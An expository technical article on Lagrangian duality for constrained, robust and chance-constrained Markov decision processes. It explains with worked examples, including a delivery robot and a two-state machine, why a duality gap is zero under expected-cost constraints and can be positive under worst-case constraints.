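# Lagrangian duality for robust and chance-constrained Markov decision processes

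## What is a duality gap in a constrained decision problem?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a controller that acts step by step in a world that responds partly at random. The controller might be a robot crossing a warehouse or software that charges and discharges a battery on a power grid. In a constrained MDP, the controller should earn as much reward as it can while keeping some other running total, such as energy used or damage done, under a limit. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that learn from experience how to act in an MDP, and safe reinforcement learning is mostly reinforcement learning under limits like this one.

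The usual way to enforce the limit is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward as a penalty, and to adjust that multiple, called a Lagrange multiplier, until the limit is met. The theory behind this method, Lagrangian duality, gives upper bounds on the reward that any policy can earn within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the reward that the best permitted policy earns. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero when the limit applies to an expected total in one known model. Their proof does not extend to limits that must hold in the worst of several models or with a given probability, and the gap can be positive in those cases.

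### States, values and policies

At each step t the controller observes a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. It then collects a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and incurs a cost c(sₜ, aₜ). The transition model P gives the probability of each next state for every pair of state and action, and nothing earlier in the run affects that probability. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later amounts: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The value of a policy π under a model P is its expected discounted total,

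R(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

Write Z for the discounted total of the costs in a single run, or episode, and C(π, P) for the expectation of Z.

Both values can also be described using occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair under a given model. R(π, P) is the sum of each pair's share times its reward, divided by 1 − γ. Expected totals are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and much of the theory of constrained MDPs depends on this linearity.

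A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the answer to a duality question can depend on which policies are allowed. A stationary policy picks actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone. A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far. With one known model and no constraint, memory does not improve the best achievable value. With several candidate models it can improve the guaranteed value a lot, as an example in Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows. From the start state, action a₁ leads to a good state (reward 1) with probability p and to a bad state (reward 0) otherwise. Action a₂ has the two probabilities swapped. Either way, the controller then returns to the start. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and the controller does not know which. The best stationary policy picks each action with probability ½ on every visit and guarantees a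 value of ½γ/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. A policy with memory can pick at random on the first visit, observe which state follows, and from then on always pick the action that leads to the good state. It guarantees γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)). At γ = 0.9, the policy with memory guarantees about 4.3 and the stationary policy about 2.4.

In a mixed policy, the controller picks one policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. *Double Duality* (2024) credits the construction to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. A mixed policy differs from an average of the policies taken state by state. Another of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a small maze in which going left twice or right twice reaches the goal, and any change of direction ends in a dead end. Picking "always left" or "always right" with equal probability at the start never fails, but averaging the two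 policies means tossing a coin at every junction, which fails half the time.

If a mixed policy picks π₁ with probability α and π₂ otherwise, its expected cost is α times that of π₁ plus (1 − α) times that of π₂. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) uses this fact to make its set of policies convex. Some history-dependent policy produces the same distribution over trajectories as the mixed policy, by a variant of Kuhn's theorem, a result from game theory that Grand-Clément recounts.

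### Four problems in one notation

Every problem in this field is to find a policy π that maximises an objective f(π) while keeping a margin g(π) at or above zero. The problems differ in how they define f and g. Below, d is the upper limit on cost, δ is the tolerated probability of failure, and U is the uncertainty set, which contains the transition models under which a robust policy must work.

| Problem | Objective f(π) | Margin g(π), at least 0 |
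|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost constrained MDP | R(π, P) | d − C(π, P) |
| Robust constrained MDP | lowest R(π, P) over P in U | d − highest C(π, P) over P in U |
| Chance constraint on a trajectory | R(π, P) | Pr(Z ≤ d) − (1 − δ) |
| Chance constraint over models | average of R(π, P) over the posterior | Pr(C(π, P) ≤ d) − (1 − δ), with P random |

A robust constrained MDP evaluates the reward and the cost separately, each under its own worst-case model. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this formulation with a drone whose battery runs out because the real world differs from the simulator. They write the constraint as a lower bound on utility, which is equivalent to an upper bound on cost, where cost is the negative of utility.

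A chance constraint limits how often a trajectory's cost exceeds a ceiling, which the expected cost alone does not determine. A policy that always incurs a cost of 1 has the same expected cost as one that incurs 10 in a tenth of episodes and nothing otherwise. If the ceiling is 2, only the second policy ever exceeds it. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the constraint depends on the whole distribution over trajectories, so it is no longer linear in the occupancy measure. They therefore let policies depend on information about the trajectory as well as the current state. The remaining budget is the natural information to track.

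A chance constraint over models accounts for the designer's uncertainty about the transition model. Given data and a posterior distribution over models, the designer requires the expected cost to stay under the ceiling with probability at least 1 − δ. A chance constraint over trajectories has the same form but allows a different kind of failure. If it allows 10% failures, about one episode in ten exceeds the ceiling. If a model constraint allows 10%, there is a one-in-ten chance that the true model is one for which the expected cost is too high in every episode. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) specifies separately the required probability of staying safe within an episode and the required confidence in that claim.

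The percentile criterion is closely related to the model version but puts the guarantee on the reward. It selects the policy with the highest return y that the policy achieves in all but a fraction δ of the posterior. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes the criterion to Delage and Mannor and reports that finding this policy is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for every case.

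### Rectangular and non-rectangular uncertainty

In practice an uncertainty set often contains every model within some distance of an estimate from data. Its size matters, but so does its shape, and in particular whether the worst case at one place restricts the worst case elsewhere. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if the worst case can be picked separately for each state-action pair, and s-rectangular if it can be picked separately for each state. Variations on the good-state, bad-state example show the difference:

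- **(s,a)-rectangular.** Action a₁ reaches the good state with probability p and action a₂ with probability q, where p and q range over [0, 1] independently. The worst case is p = q = 0 whatever the policy does, and randomising gains nothing.
- **s-rectangular only.** Action a₁ reaches the good state with probability p and action a₂ with probability 1 − p. Any p that hurts one action helps the other. A policy that picks a₁ with probability x reaches the good state with probability xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), and the minimum of this over p is the smaller of x and 1 − x. A coin toss guarantees ½, while either action alone guarantees 0.
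- **Non-rectangular.** One parameter p governs the transitions out of two different states. A value of p that is bad in one state may be good in the other, so the worst case has to strike a compromise between them.

Grand-Clément shows that computing the worst-case value of even one fixed policy is NP-hard for a general convex uncertainty set. A rectangular set makes this feasible because the computation can proceed state by state. If an s-rectangular set is also convex and compact (closed and bounded), some stationary policy is optimal. These results concern robust MDPs without constraints. Grand-Clément also proves "strong duality" for such sets, meaning that the optimal value is the same whether the policy or the model is chosen first. This result does not involve Lagrange multipliers, and a robust constrained MDP over a rectangular set can still have a duality gap.

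### The Lagrangian and its two values

The Lagrangian adds the weighted margin to the objective:

L(π, λ) = f(π) + λ g(π), with λ ≥ 0.

With several constraints, each margin has its own multiplier. For the expected-cost problem, L is the value of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, plus the constant λd, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. Wang and colleagues point out that this reduction fails in the robust problem. The worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the cost, so the weighted sum of the two robust values is no longer the value of a single combined reward.

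The primal value is the highest f(π) among policies with g(π) ≥ 0. For the dual value, let D(λ) be the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies, safe or not, and minimise D(λ) over λ ≥ 0. (If no policy attains a maximum, read it as the least upper bound. Duality compares optimal values and does not need an optimal policy to exist, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) observes.)

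The dual value is never below the primal value. This is weak duality, and the proof takes two lines. For every λ ≥ 0 and every policy π with g(π) ≥ 0,

f(π) ≤ f(π) + λ g(π) ≤ D(λ).

Now take the best such policy on the left and the lowest D(λ) on the right.

The argument does not depend on what f and g are, so weak duality holds in all four problems and for every class of policies. The duality gap is the dual value minus the primal value, and strong duality means the gap is zero. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the difference as the primal value minus the dual value in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, though they also refer to a positive gap.

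Theorems about strong duality nearly always assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet the constraint by a margin, so that g(π) ≥ ζ for some ζ > 0. This condition keeps the multiplier finite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so D(0) is at most 1/(1 − γ). The Slater policy makes D(λ) at least λζ, so no λ above 1/(ζ(1 − γ)) can minimise D. Wang and colleagues use a bound twice as large to confine λ to a fixed interval during training.

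### Where the gap comes from

Each policy π is a point on a graph with its margin g(π) on the horizontal axis and its objective f(π) on the vertical axis. The perturbation function v(u) is the best objective among policies whose margin is at least u, so v(0) is the primal value. Increasing u tightens the constraint, so v never rises as u increases.

For a fixed λ, consider the straight line whose height at margin u is D(λ) − λu. By the definition of D(λ), every policy's point lies on or below this line, and the line touches the cloud of points. It crosses the vertical axis at height D(λ), so minimising over λ finds the line with the lowest crossing. A straight line that passes above two points also passes above the segment between them, so it cannot enter a dent in the cloud. The lowest crossing is the height at u = 0 of the concave hull of v, the smallest concave function that is nowhere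 below v. *Min Common/Max Crossing Duality* (Bertsekas, 2008) builds duality theory on the mirror image of this picture, with minimisation in place of maximisation.

Under Slater's condition, the gap therefore equals the distance between v and its concave hull at zero. If v is concave, there is no gap. Paternain and colleagues use this argument for expected costs.

Without Slater's condition, even a convex problem can have a duality gap. The Stanford CME 307 lecture notes on convex optimisation give the example of minimising e⁻ˣ subject to x²/y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1. The first constraint forces x = 0, so the primal value is 1. If that constraint is relaxed to x²/y ≤ ε for any positive ε, x can grow without limit as long as y grows fast enough, so e⁻ˣ can get arbitrarily close to 0. The optimal value therefore jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as ε is positive. The dual value is 0, so the gap is 1.

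Three policies are enough to produce an ordinary duality gap, which arises when the set of achievable rewards and margins is not convex. Suppose a delivery robot has three fixed routes and cannot randomise. The long route has reward 0 and cost 0, the middle route has reward 2 and cost 1, and the short route has reward 10 and cost 2. The cost limit is 1, so the margins are 1, 0 and −1. Slater's condition holds because the long route has a positive margin. The best permitted route is the middle one, so the primal value is 2. The Lagrangian values of the three routes are λ, 2 and 10 − λ. Their maximum is minimised at λ = 5, which gives a dual value of 5 and a gap of 3.

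When the penalty λ is below 5, the short route scores highest and the robot breaks the limit. When λ is above 5, the long route scores highest and the robot earns nothing. At λ = 5 these two routes tie, and the middle route, which is the best one permitted, scores three points less. No value of λ makes the middle route score highest, so neither tuning λ by hand nor solving the dual problem exactly will find it.

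A lottery that picks the long or short route with equal probability earns 5 on average at an average cost of 1. This closes the duality gap if the limit applies to the average cost, but the robot would still exceed the limit in half of its episodes, which the user may not want. In a robust problem, the effect of a lottery also depends on how one scores it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, average each policy's own worst case, which is more pessimistic than using a single worst-case model for the whole lottery.

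Ma and colleagues conclude that when a robust problem has a duality gap, primal-dual methods, which improve the policy on the Lagrangian while adjusting λ according to the violation, may fail to find the best feasible policy. A gap does not rule out convergence to that policy, however. A gap also makes the dual value a poor standard for judging policies. The dual value is still a valid upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn, but the middle route, which earns 2 against a bound of 5, looks like a poor solution even though it is the best feasible one.

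## Why is there no gap when the constraint is an expected cost in one known model?

The delivery robot had a duality gap because it could choose only among three routes, with no intermediate options. In an MDP with one known model, if the controller may randomise, then for any two policies and any weights there is a third policy whose expected reward and expected cost are the weighted averages of theirs. The perturbation function is therefore concave, and the duality gap is zero.

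*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gives the standard account for finite state spaces. Altman determines which occupancy measures a controller can achieve and uses this to rewrite the control problem as a linear program, in which a linear function is maximised subject to linear equations and inequalities. A Lagrangian then yields the dual program.

### The achievable occupancy measures form a convex set

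In symbols, the occupancy measure of a policy is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These shares are never negative and add up to 1. Not every set of numbers with those properties is achievable, though, because a controller can be in a state only if it started there or moved there. Let ν(s) be the probability that an episode starts in state s. The flow equations do the bookkeeping, with one equation for each state s′:

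Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ν(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a).

The left side is the total share of s′. On the right, the first term comes from episodes that start in s′, and the second comes from transitions into s′, each weighted by γ relative to the step before it. The equations hold for every policy, even one that depends on the history or is chosen at random at the start, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

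Conversely, every nonnegative solution of the flow equations belongs to some policy. Given a solution μ, let the controller pick action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′),

and let it act arbitrarily in states whose total share is zero. Fixing this policy turns the flow equations into a linear system with one unknown per state, namely the state's total share. Because γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. The totals in μ solve it, and so do the totals that the policy actually produces, so the two agree. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, use the same division to turn a solution of the linear program into a policy, and they credit Altman with the theorem that this policy is optimal.

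The achievable occupancy measures are thus exactly the nonnegative solutions of a list of linear equations. If μ₁ and μ₂ are solutions, then so is αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂ for any α between 0 and 1, which means the set is convex. Using memory or lotteries doesn't improve the result in this problem, because a stationary policy can produce any occupancy measure that they produce.

A policy's value is usually not a concave function of its action probabilities, which is why papers describe constrained reinforcement learning as non-convex. But the value is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, and the flow equations that constrain the occupancy measure are also linear because their transition probabilities are fixed numbers.

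### From convexity to strong duality

Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in μ, so the constrained problem becomes:

maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)
subject to Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d, the flow equations, and μ ≥ 0.

If u₁ and u₂ are two levels of strictness, the average of their best occupancy measures meets the average strictness and earns the average reward. The best occupancy measure at the average strictness does at least as well, so the perturbation function v is concave. Paternain and colleagues prove strong duality this way for bounded rewards and for finite or continuous sets of states and actions, taking the convexity of the set of occupancy measures from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar. The result for finite problems was already two decades old. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual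 Methods*, call the proof standard and cite both Altman's book and Paternain and colleagues for it.

In a finite problem, strong duality does not even need Slater's condition. The duality theorem for linear programs requires only that some policy meets the limit, with or without room to spare. Paternain and colleagues assume the condition because their problem may be infinite. In the finite case its main use is to bound the multiplier. Suppose a policy π̄ has margin ξ > 0, and let λ* be a multiplier that minimises D. By strong duality, D(λ*) equals the primal value f*, so

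f* = D(λ*) ≥ f(π̄) + λ* ξ, and hence λ* ≤ (f* − f(π̄)) / ξ.

Ding and colleagues prove this bound. It is often much tighter than the general bound based on the largest possible reward, because it compares the best permitted policy with one particular safe policy.

Since v is concave, v(u) never exceeds v(0) − λ*u, where λ* is the multiplier. Loosening the limit by b therefore raises the best reward by at most λ*b.

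### A two-state machine

Ma and colleagues devised a two-state MDP for the robust problem, where its transition probability p is uncertain. With p known, it is a good test of the theory above. The process starts in state s₀. Action a₀ keeps it in s₀, while a₁ moves it to s₁ with probability 1 − p and leaves it in s₀ with probability p. From s₁ it always returns to s₀. The reward is 1 in s₀ and 0 in s₁, and V₀ denotes its expected discounted total. The constrained quantity is 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₀, and its expected discounted total, V₁, must be at least ρ, so the margin is V₁ − ρ.

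Let γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5. Call the shares of (s₀, a₀), (s₀, a₁) and s₁ x, y and z. The flow equation for s₁ is z = γ(1 − p)y = y/4, and the three shares add up to 1. The solutions form a line segment from (1, 0, 0), where the machine always plays a₀, to (0, 0.8, 0.2), where it always plays a₁. The totals are V₀ = 2(x + y) and V₁ = 2z, so

V₀ = 2 − V₁, with V₁ between 0 and 0.4.

If ρ = 0.1, the best permitted policy has V₁ = 0.1 and V₀ = 1.9. Its shares are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, so it plays a₁ on 0.2/0.95 = 4/19 of its visits to s₀, or about 21%.

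For the dual value, substitute the line into the Lagrangian:

L = V₀ + λ(V₁ − 0.1) = 2 − 0.1λ + (λ − 1)V₁.

When λ is below 1, the maximum is at V₁ = 0 and D(λ) = 2 − 0.1λ. When λ is above 1, the maximum is at V₁ = 0.4 and D(λ) = 1.6 + 0.3λ. D is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals the primal value of 1.9. Always playing a₁ earns 1.6 and leaves a margin of 0.3, so λ* can be at most (1.9 − 1.6)/0.3 = 1, and this bound is exact here.

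| Policy in s₀ | V₀ | V₁ | L at λ = 0.9 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a₀ | 2.0 | 0 | 1.91 | 1.90 | 1.89 |
| a₁ with probability 4/19 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| always a₁ | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.93 |

The zero gap depends on randomisation. If the machine had to take the same action on every visit to s₀, only the top and bottom rows of the table would remain. Only the bottom row satisfies the constraint, so the primal value would fall to 1.6. For every λ, one of these two deterministic policies maximises the Lagrangian even when randomisation is allowed, so the dual value would stay at 1.9 and the gap would be 0.3.

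Any restriction on the policies can have this effect, and in practice a neural network restricts them. Paternain and colleagues therefore consider policy classes that can imitate any policy to within ε in every state, measured by the total difference in action probabilities. They prove that the parametrised dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most a constant times ε. The constant grows with the Lagrange multipliers and as γ approaches 1. In their grid-world test, they forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike. The gap widened as the groups grew, and with the largest groups the agent failed to learn the task. They also concede that many networks in use don't satisfy this imitation condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

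### The right multiplier does not pick out the right policy

At λ = 1, every policy for this machine has a Lagrangian value of 1.90, including those not in the table. Solving the dual problem exactly gives the best permitted reward, 1.9, and λ* = 1. Maximising the Lagrangian at λ = 1 may then return "always a₀", but this policy breaks the constraint and never visits s₁. Changing λ doesn't help, because the maximiser is "always a₀" for any λ below 1 and "always a₁" for any λ above 1.

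This is a milder trouble than the delivery robot's. No multiplier made the robot's best permitted route a maximiser of the Lagrangian. Under strong duality, every optimal policy π* does maximise the Lagrangian at λ*, because

f(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ f(π*) + λ* g(π*) ≥ f(π*),

and the two ends are equal. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a one-way inclusion: the optimal policies are among the maximisers, but other policies may be there as well.

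They also explain why such ties are common. With λ fixed, the Lagrangian is the objective of an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained MDP often has only randomised ones. Whenever randomisation is necessary, the deterministic maximiser and the randomised optimum therefore tie at λ*. Their example is a robot that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. The optimal multipliers are both 1, so the robot collects the same reward everywhere and every policy maximises the Lagrangian.

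One remedy is to average the occupancy measures of several maximisers. In the two-state machine, weights of ¾ on "always a₀" and ¼ on "always a₁" give the average occupancy measure (0.75, 0.2, 0.05), and dividing as before recovers the optimal policy. Averaging the action probabilities instead would mean playing a₁ with probability ¼, which gives V₁ ≈ 0.118 and V₀ ≈ 1.882. That policy satisfies the constraint but is not optimal, and in a larger problem the same mistake could break the constraint. Picking one of the two policies at random at the start, with the same weights, also gives the right expected totals. For a small problem, a program can keep a running average of the occupancy measures in a table. With neural networks, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, averaging the parameters does not average the policies, and storing every network in the sequence is impractical.

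Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier λ to the state and train a single policy on many sampled values of λ, so that it learns to maximise the Lagrangian for each. After training, the controller keeps updating λ at regular intervals, raising it if the constrained quantity has fallen short and lowering it otherwise, so λ tracks the accumulated shortfall. As λ changes, the controller switches between policies, none of which solves the problem alone.

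For tasks judged by long-run averages, the run provably meets every constraint with probability 1, and its expected reward differs from the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size of λ. In a simulation with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The method suits tasks that go on indefinitely. The theorem does not cover short episodes, which may end while the controller is still following the wrong one of the policies it switches between.

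**Regularisation.** The tie also disappears if the designer adds a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Suppose each visit to s₀ adds a reward of 0.01 times the entropy (in natural logarithms) of the action choice there. The best multiplier moves from 1 to about 0.95, and at that value playing a₁ with probability 4/19 is the only maximiser. Raising λ by 0.01 from there changes V₁ by only about 0.02, whereas without the bonus an arbitrarily small error in λ can move V₁ from 0 to 0.4. A smaller bonus makes V₁ more sensitive to λ, while a larger one favours policies that are more random than the best permitted policy. That bias has no effect in this machine, because only one occupancy measure has V₁ = 0.1, but in general it reduces the reward somewhat.

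### Primal-dual methods and their guarantees

Solving the linear program directly requires the transition probabilities, and reinforcement learning usually has only samples. A primal-dual method gets by with estimates of the values. It repeats two steps:

1. Change the policy so as to raise the Lagrangian at the current λ.
2. Replace λ by max(0, λ − η g(π)), where η is a step size. A violation raises λ, and a positive margin lowers it.

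If step 1 solves the whole MDP before λ changes, the method is dual descent. Paternain and colleagues prove that it brings D(λ) close to the primal value, with an error that depends on the step size, the accuracy of the inner solver and the richness of the policy class. The theorem is about the value of the dual function, and the tie at λ = 1 shows that we may learn little from that value about the current policy.

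In the two-state machine, dual descent plays "always a₀" while λ is below 1, which misses the target by 0.1 and raises λ by 0.1η. Once λ exceeds 1, it plays "always a₁", which overshoots by 0.3 and lowers λ by 0.3η. λ must rise three times for each fall to stay near 1, so dual descent plays the first policy in three quarters of the rounds and the second in one quarter. These are the weights that recover the optimum by averaging, although the policy played from round to round never settles.

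Ding and colleagues prove an average-iterate guarantee for a method that needs less computation, taking a single gradient step on the policy between updates of λ. It uses the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's behaviour rather than in its parameters. After T rounds, the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation are both of order 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. This rate does not depend on the number of states or actions, and it holds even though the reward is not concave in the parameters. When the gradients are estimated from sampled trajectories, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories.

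The average can converge even when the individual policies do not. In the machine's cycle, the average reward is exactly 1.9 and the average V₁ is exactly 0.1, yet three rounds out of four break the constraint and the fourth gives up 0.3 in reward. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to deploying the average by drawing one of the run's policies at random, because the user has to store every policy and the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw, so the selected policy may violate it badly.

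Bai and colleagues avoid the lottery by updating the occupancy measure directly and returning its average. Normalizing that average in each state gives one stationary policy. They also aim at a slightly stricter limit than the real one, so that the remaining error does not violate the real limit. With a simulator that they can query at any state and action, their method needs about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best reward without violating the expected-cost limit. The best earlier method with no violation needed about 1/ε⁵. In the two-state machine, raising the target from 0.10 to 0.11 would lower the reward by 0.01, because the Lagrange multiplier is 1.

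### Guarantees for the final policy

Most users deploy the final policy from training, and a last-iterate guarantee bounds that policy's error. Until recently, many such guarantees required every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. The two-state machine fails this condition because it always starts in s₀. Other guarantees covered only one constraint, or applied to methods that solved an MDP almost completely between updates of λ. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (May 2026), by the same four researchers as the later paper of Lu and colleagues, argued that no existing last-iterate algorithm was both backed by theory and practical for large problems. The method it proposed adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, which breaks ties like the one at λ = 1. That method still needed the assumption about starting states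 and on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations.

The later paper drops the assumption and handles any number of constraints. Lu and colleagues add an entropy bonus to the policy's objective and a quadratic term that keeps the multipliers small, both with weights of order ε. The bonus makes the maximiser unique for each λ, so the algorithm can find the multiplier first and then compute the policy from it, which failed for the unregularised machine. If the algorithm solves the inner MDP accurately in every round, it needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations in total, again up to logarithmic factors.

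A single gradient step per round can replace an accurate inner solution, because successive values of λ are close together and the best policy changes only a little between rounds. This turns dual descent into an ordinary primal-dual method that needs about 1/ε⁵ evaluations. The number falls to 1/ε^3.5 if training starts from a nearly optimal policy for the initial λ, and with K policy steps per round it becomes 1/ε^(2 + 3/2ᴷ), or 1/ε^2.75 for two steps. For policies stored as tables, the only earlier rate that Lu and colleagues list without the assumption about starting states was 1/ε¹⁰, for problems with a finite horizon.

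A one-state problem much like the two-state machine illustrates the difference. One action earns the reward, the other earns the constrained quantity, and the constraint requires the second action at least 70% of the time. The earlier natural-gradient method of Ding and colleagues oscillates, while the regularised method settles on the right proportions of the two actions. The remaining experiments are also small, with 21 and 25 states.

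For larger problems, Lu and colleagues prove the 1/ε^3.5 rate for log-linear policies, whose action probabilities are exponentials of weighted sums of features, normalized to sum to one. The features must represent the value of every action to within an error of order ε⁴, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires an error of about 0.0001, ignoring constants. Earlier last-iterate results for general policy classes assume a non-degeneracy condition that fails even for log-linear policies. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation, including neural networks, to future work.

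## How does a worst-case constraint open a gap?

The two-state machine has no duality gap when its transition probability p is known. It has a gap when the designer knows only that p lies in some range and wants guarantees that hold for every value in that range, even though the states, actions and rewards are the same. The value of p that is worst for the reward is best for the constraint, so the robust problem evaluates each policy's reward under one model and its constraint under another.

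### The weighted sum no longer belongs to one model

When the model is known, the Lagrangian merges reward and cost into the single reward r − λc. It is then linear in both the occupancy measure and λ, so strong duality follows from Sion's minimax theorem, which gives conditions for swapping a maximum and a minimum. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, identify the merger as the step that fails under robustness. In a robust problem, the reward total uses the policy's occupancy measure in the worst model for the reward, while the cost total uses its occupancy measure in the worst model for the cost. Reward and cost can no longer be merged because they are summed over two different measures.

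Suppose the machine earns the reward in s₀, which represents production, and the constrained quantity in s₁, which represents maintenance. Action a₁ then requests maintenance, and the request succeeds with probability 1 − p. Let p lie anywhere in [0.25, 0.75] and let γ = 0.5. Production suffers if requests succeed often, and the machine gets too little maintenance if they rarely succeed.

At λ = 1, the merged reward is 1 in both states, so its discounted total is 2 for every policy and every p, and its worst-case value is also 2. For the policy "always a₁", the separate worst cases are V₀ = 16/11, at p = 0.25, and V₁ = 2/9, at p = 0.75. They add up to about 1.68. The robust Lagrangian contains this lower figure because it adds two worst cases that cannot both occur.

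The formulation is still valid. A designer who wants separate guarantees on production and maintenance needs both worst cases, since either could be the real one.

### The trade-off curve sags

A failed proof does not show that the result is false, so the next step is to calculate the machine's primal and dual values. Let q be the probability that a stationary policy plays a₁ in s₀. By the flow equation for s₁, the share of time in s₁ is γq(1 − p) times the share in s₀. The two shares add up to 1, which gives

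(1 − γ)V₀ = 1 / (1 + γq(1 − p)),
(1 − γ)V₁ = γq(1 − p) / (1 + γq(1 − p)).

For any q above zero, a larger 1 − p lowers V₀ and raises V₁. The worst case for the reward is therefore the largest possible value of 1 − p, h = 0.75, and the worst case for the constraint is the smallest, l = 0.25. Their ratio is k = h/l = 3.

Now write u for the worst-case value of (1 − γ)V₁. Then u = γql/(1 + γql), which rearranges to γql = u/(1 − u). Multiplying by k gives γqh = ku/(1 − u), and substituting this into the formula for the reward gives the worst-case trade-off:

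(1 − γ)V₀ = (1 − u) / (1 + (k − 1)u).

If p is known, k = 1 and the curve is the straight line 1 − u. For any k above 1, the second derivative, 2k(k − 1)/(1 + (k − 1)u)³, is positive, so the curve is convex and lies below that line except at its ends. Because V₀ falls as V₁ rises, the best policy for a given requirement meets it exactly, so the perturbation function follows this convex curve, whereas strong duality would require it to be concave.

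The slope of the curve gives the reward that the machine loses per unit of V₁. With p known, this rate is 1 throughout. In the robust problem with k = 3 and γ = 0.5, it starts at 3 and falls to about 2 by the time the machine always plays a₁. The first bit of maintenance therefore loses the most reward per unit of V₁, whereas on a concave curve the rate would rise.

The reward lost per unit of V₁ gained falls as q increases because time in s₀ is limited. The more time the machine spends in s₁, the less often it is in s₀, where it could play a₁ again, so each further increase in q has less effect than the one before. In a single model, this slows the loss of reward and the gain in V₁ equally, so their ratio stays constant. In the robust problem, the slowdown is stronger in the reward's model, where three requests in four succeed, than in the constraint's model, where only one in four does.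 The loss of reward therefore levels off sooner than the gain in V₁.

### The gap at ρ = 0.1

For γ = 0.5, the curve is V₀ = (2 − V₁)/(1 + V₁), with V₁ between 0 and 2/9. Require V₁ to be at least ρ = 0.1. Slater's condition holds, because "always a₁" exceeds the requirement by 11/90, or about 0.12. The best permitted stationary policy plays a₁ on 8/19 of its visits to s₀, about 42%, and its worst-case reward is

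1.9/1.1 = 19/11 ≈ 1.727.

For the dual value, note that the Lagrangian adds a linear function of V₁ to a convex curve. The sum is convex too, so for every λ its maximum is at one of the ends. "Always a₀" scores 2 − λ/10, and "always a₁" scores 16/11 + 11λ/90. The larger of these two scores is lowest where they are equal, at λ = 27/11 ≈ 2.45, and there

D(λ) = 193/110 ≈ 1.755.

The duality gap is 193/110 − 190/110 = 3/110, or about 0.027.

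| Probability of a₁ in s₀ | Worst-case V₀ | Worst-case V₁ | Lagrangian at λ = 27/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.2 | 1.860 | 0.049 | 1.735 |
| 8/19 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| 0.7 | 1.584 | 0.161 | 1.734 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

With p known, every policy in this machine had the same Lagrangian value at the best multiplier, so the best permitted policy was one of the maximisers. Under robustness, only the two deterministic policies tie for the maximum, and all the policies between them have lower values. Changing λ does not make the best permitted policy a maximiser. At λ = 300/121 ≈ 2.48, the slope of the Lagrangian is zero at that policy, but the function is convex, so the policy has the lowest value. A lottery between the two deterministic policies reaches the dual value, so the gap exists only because the controller is limited to stationary policies.

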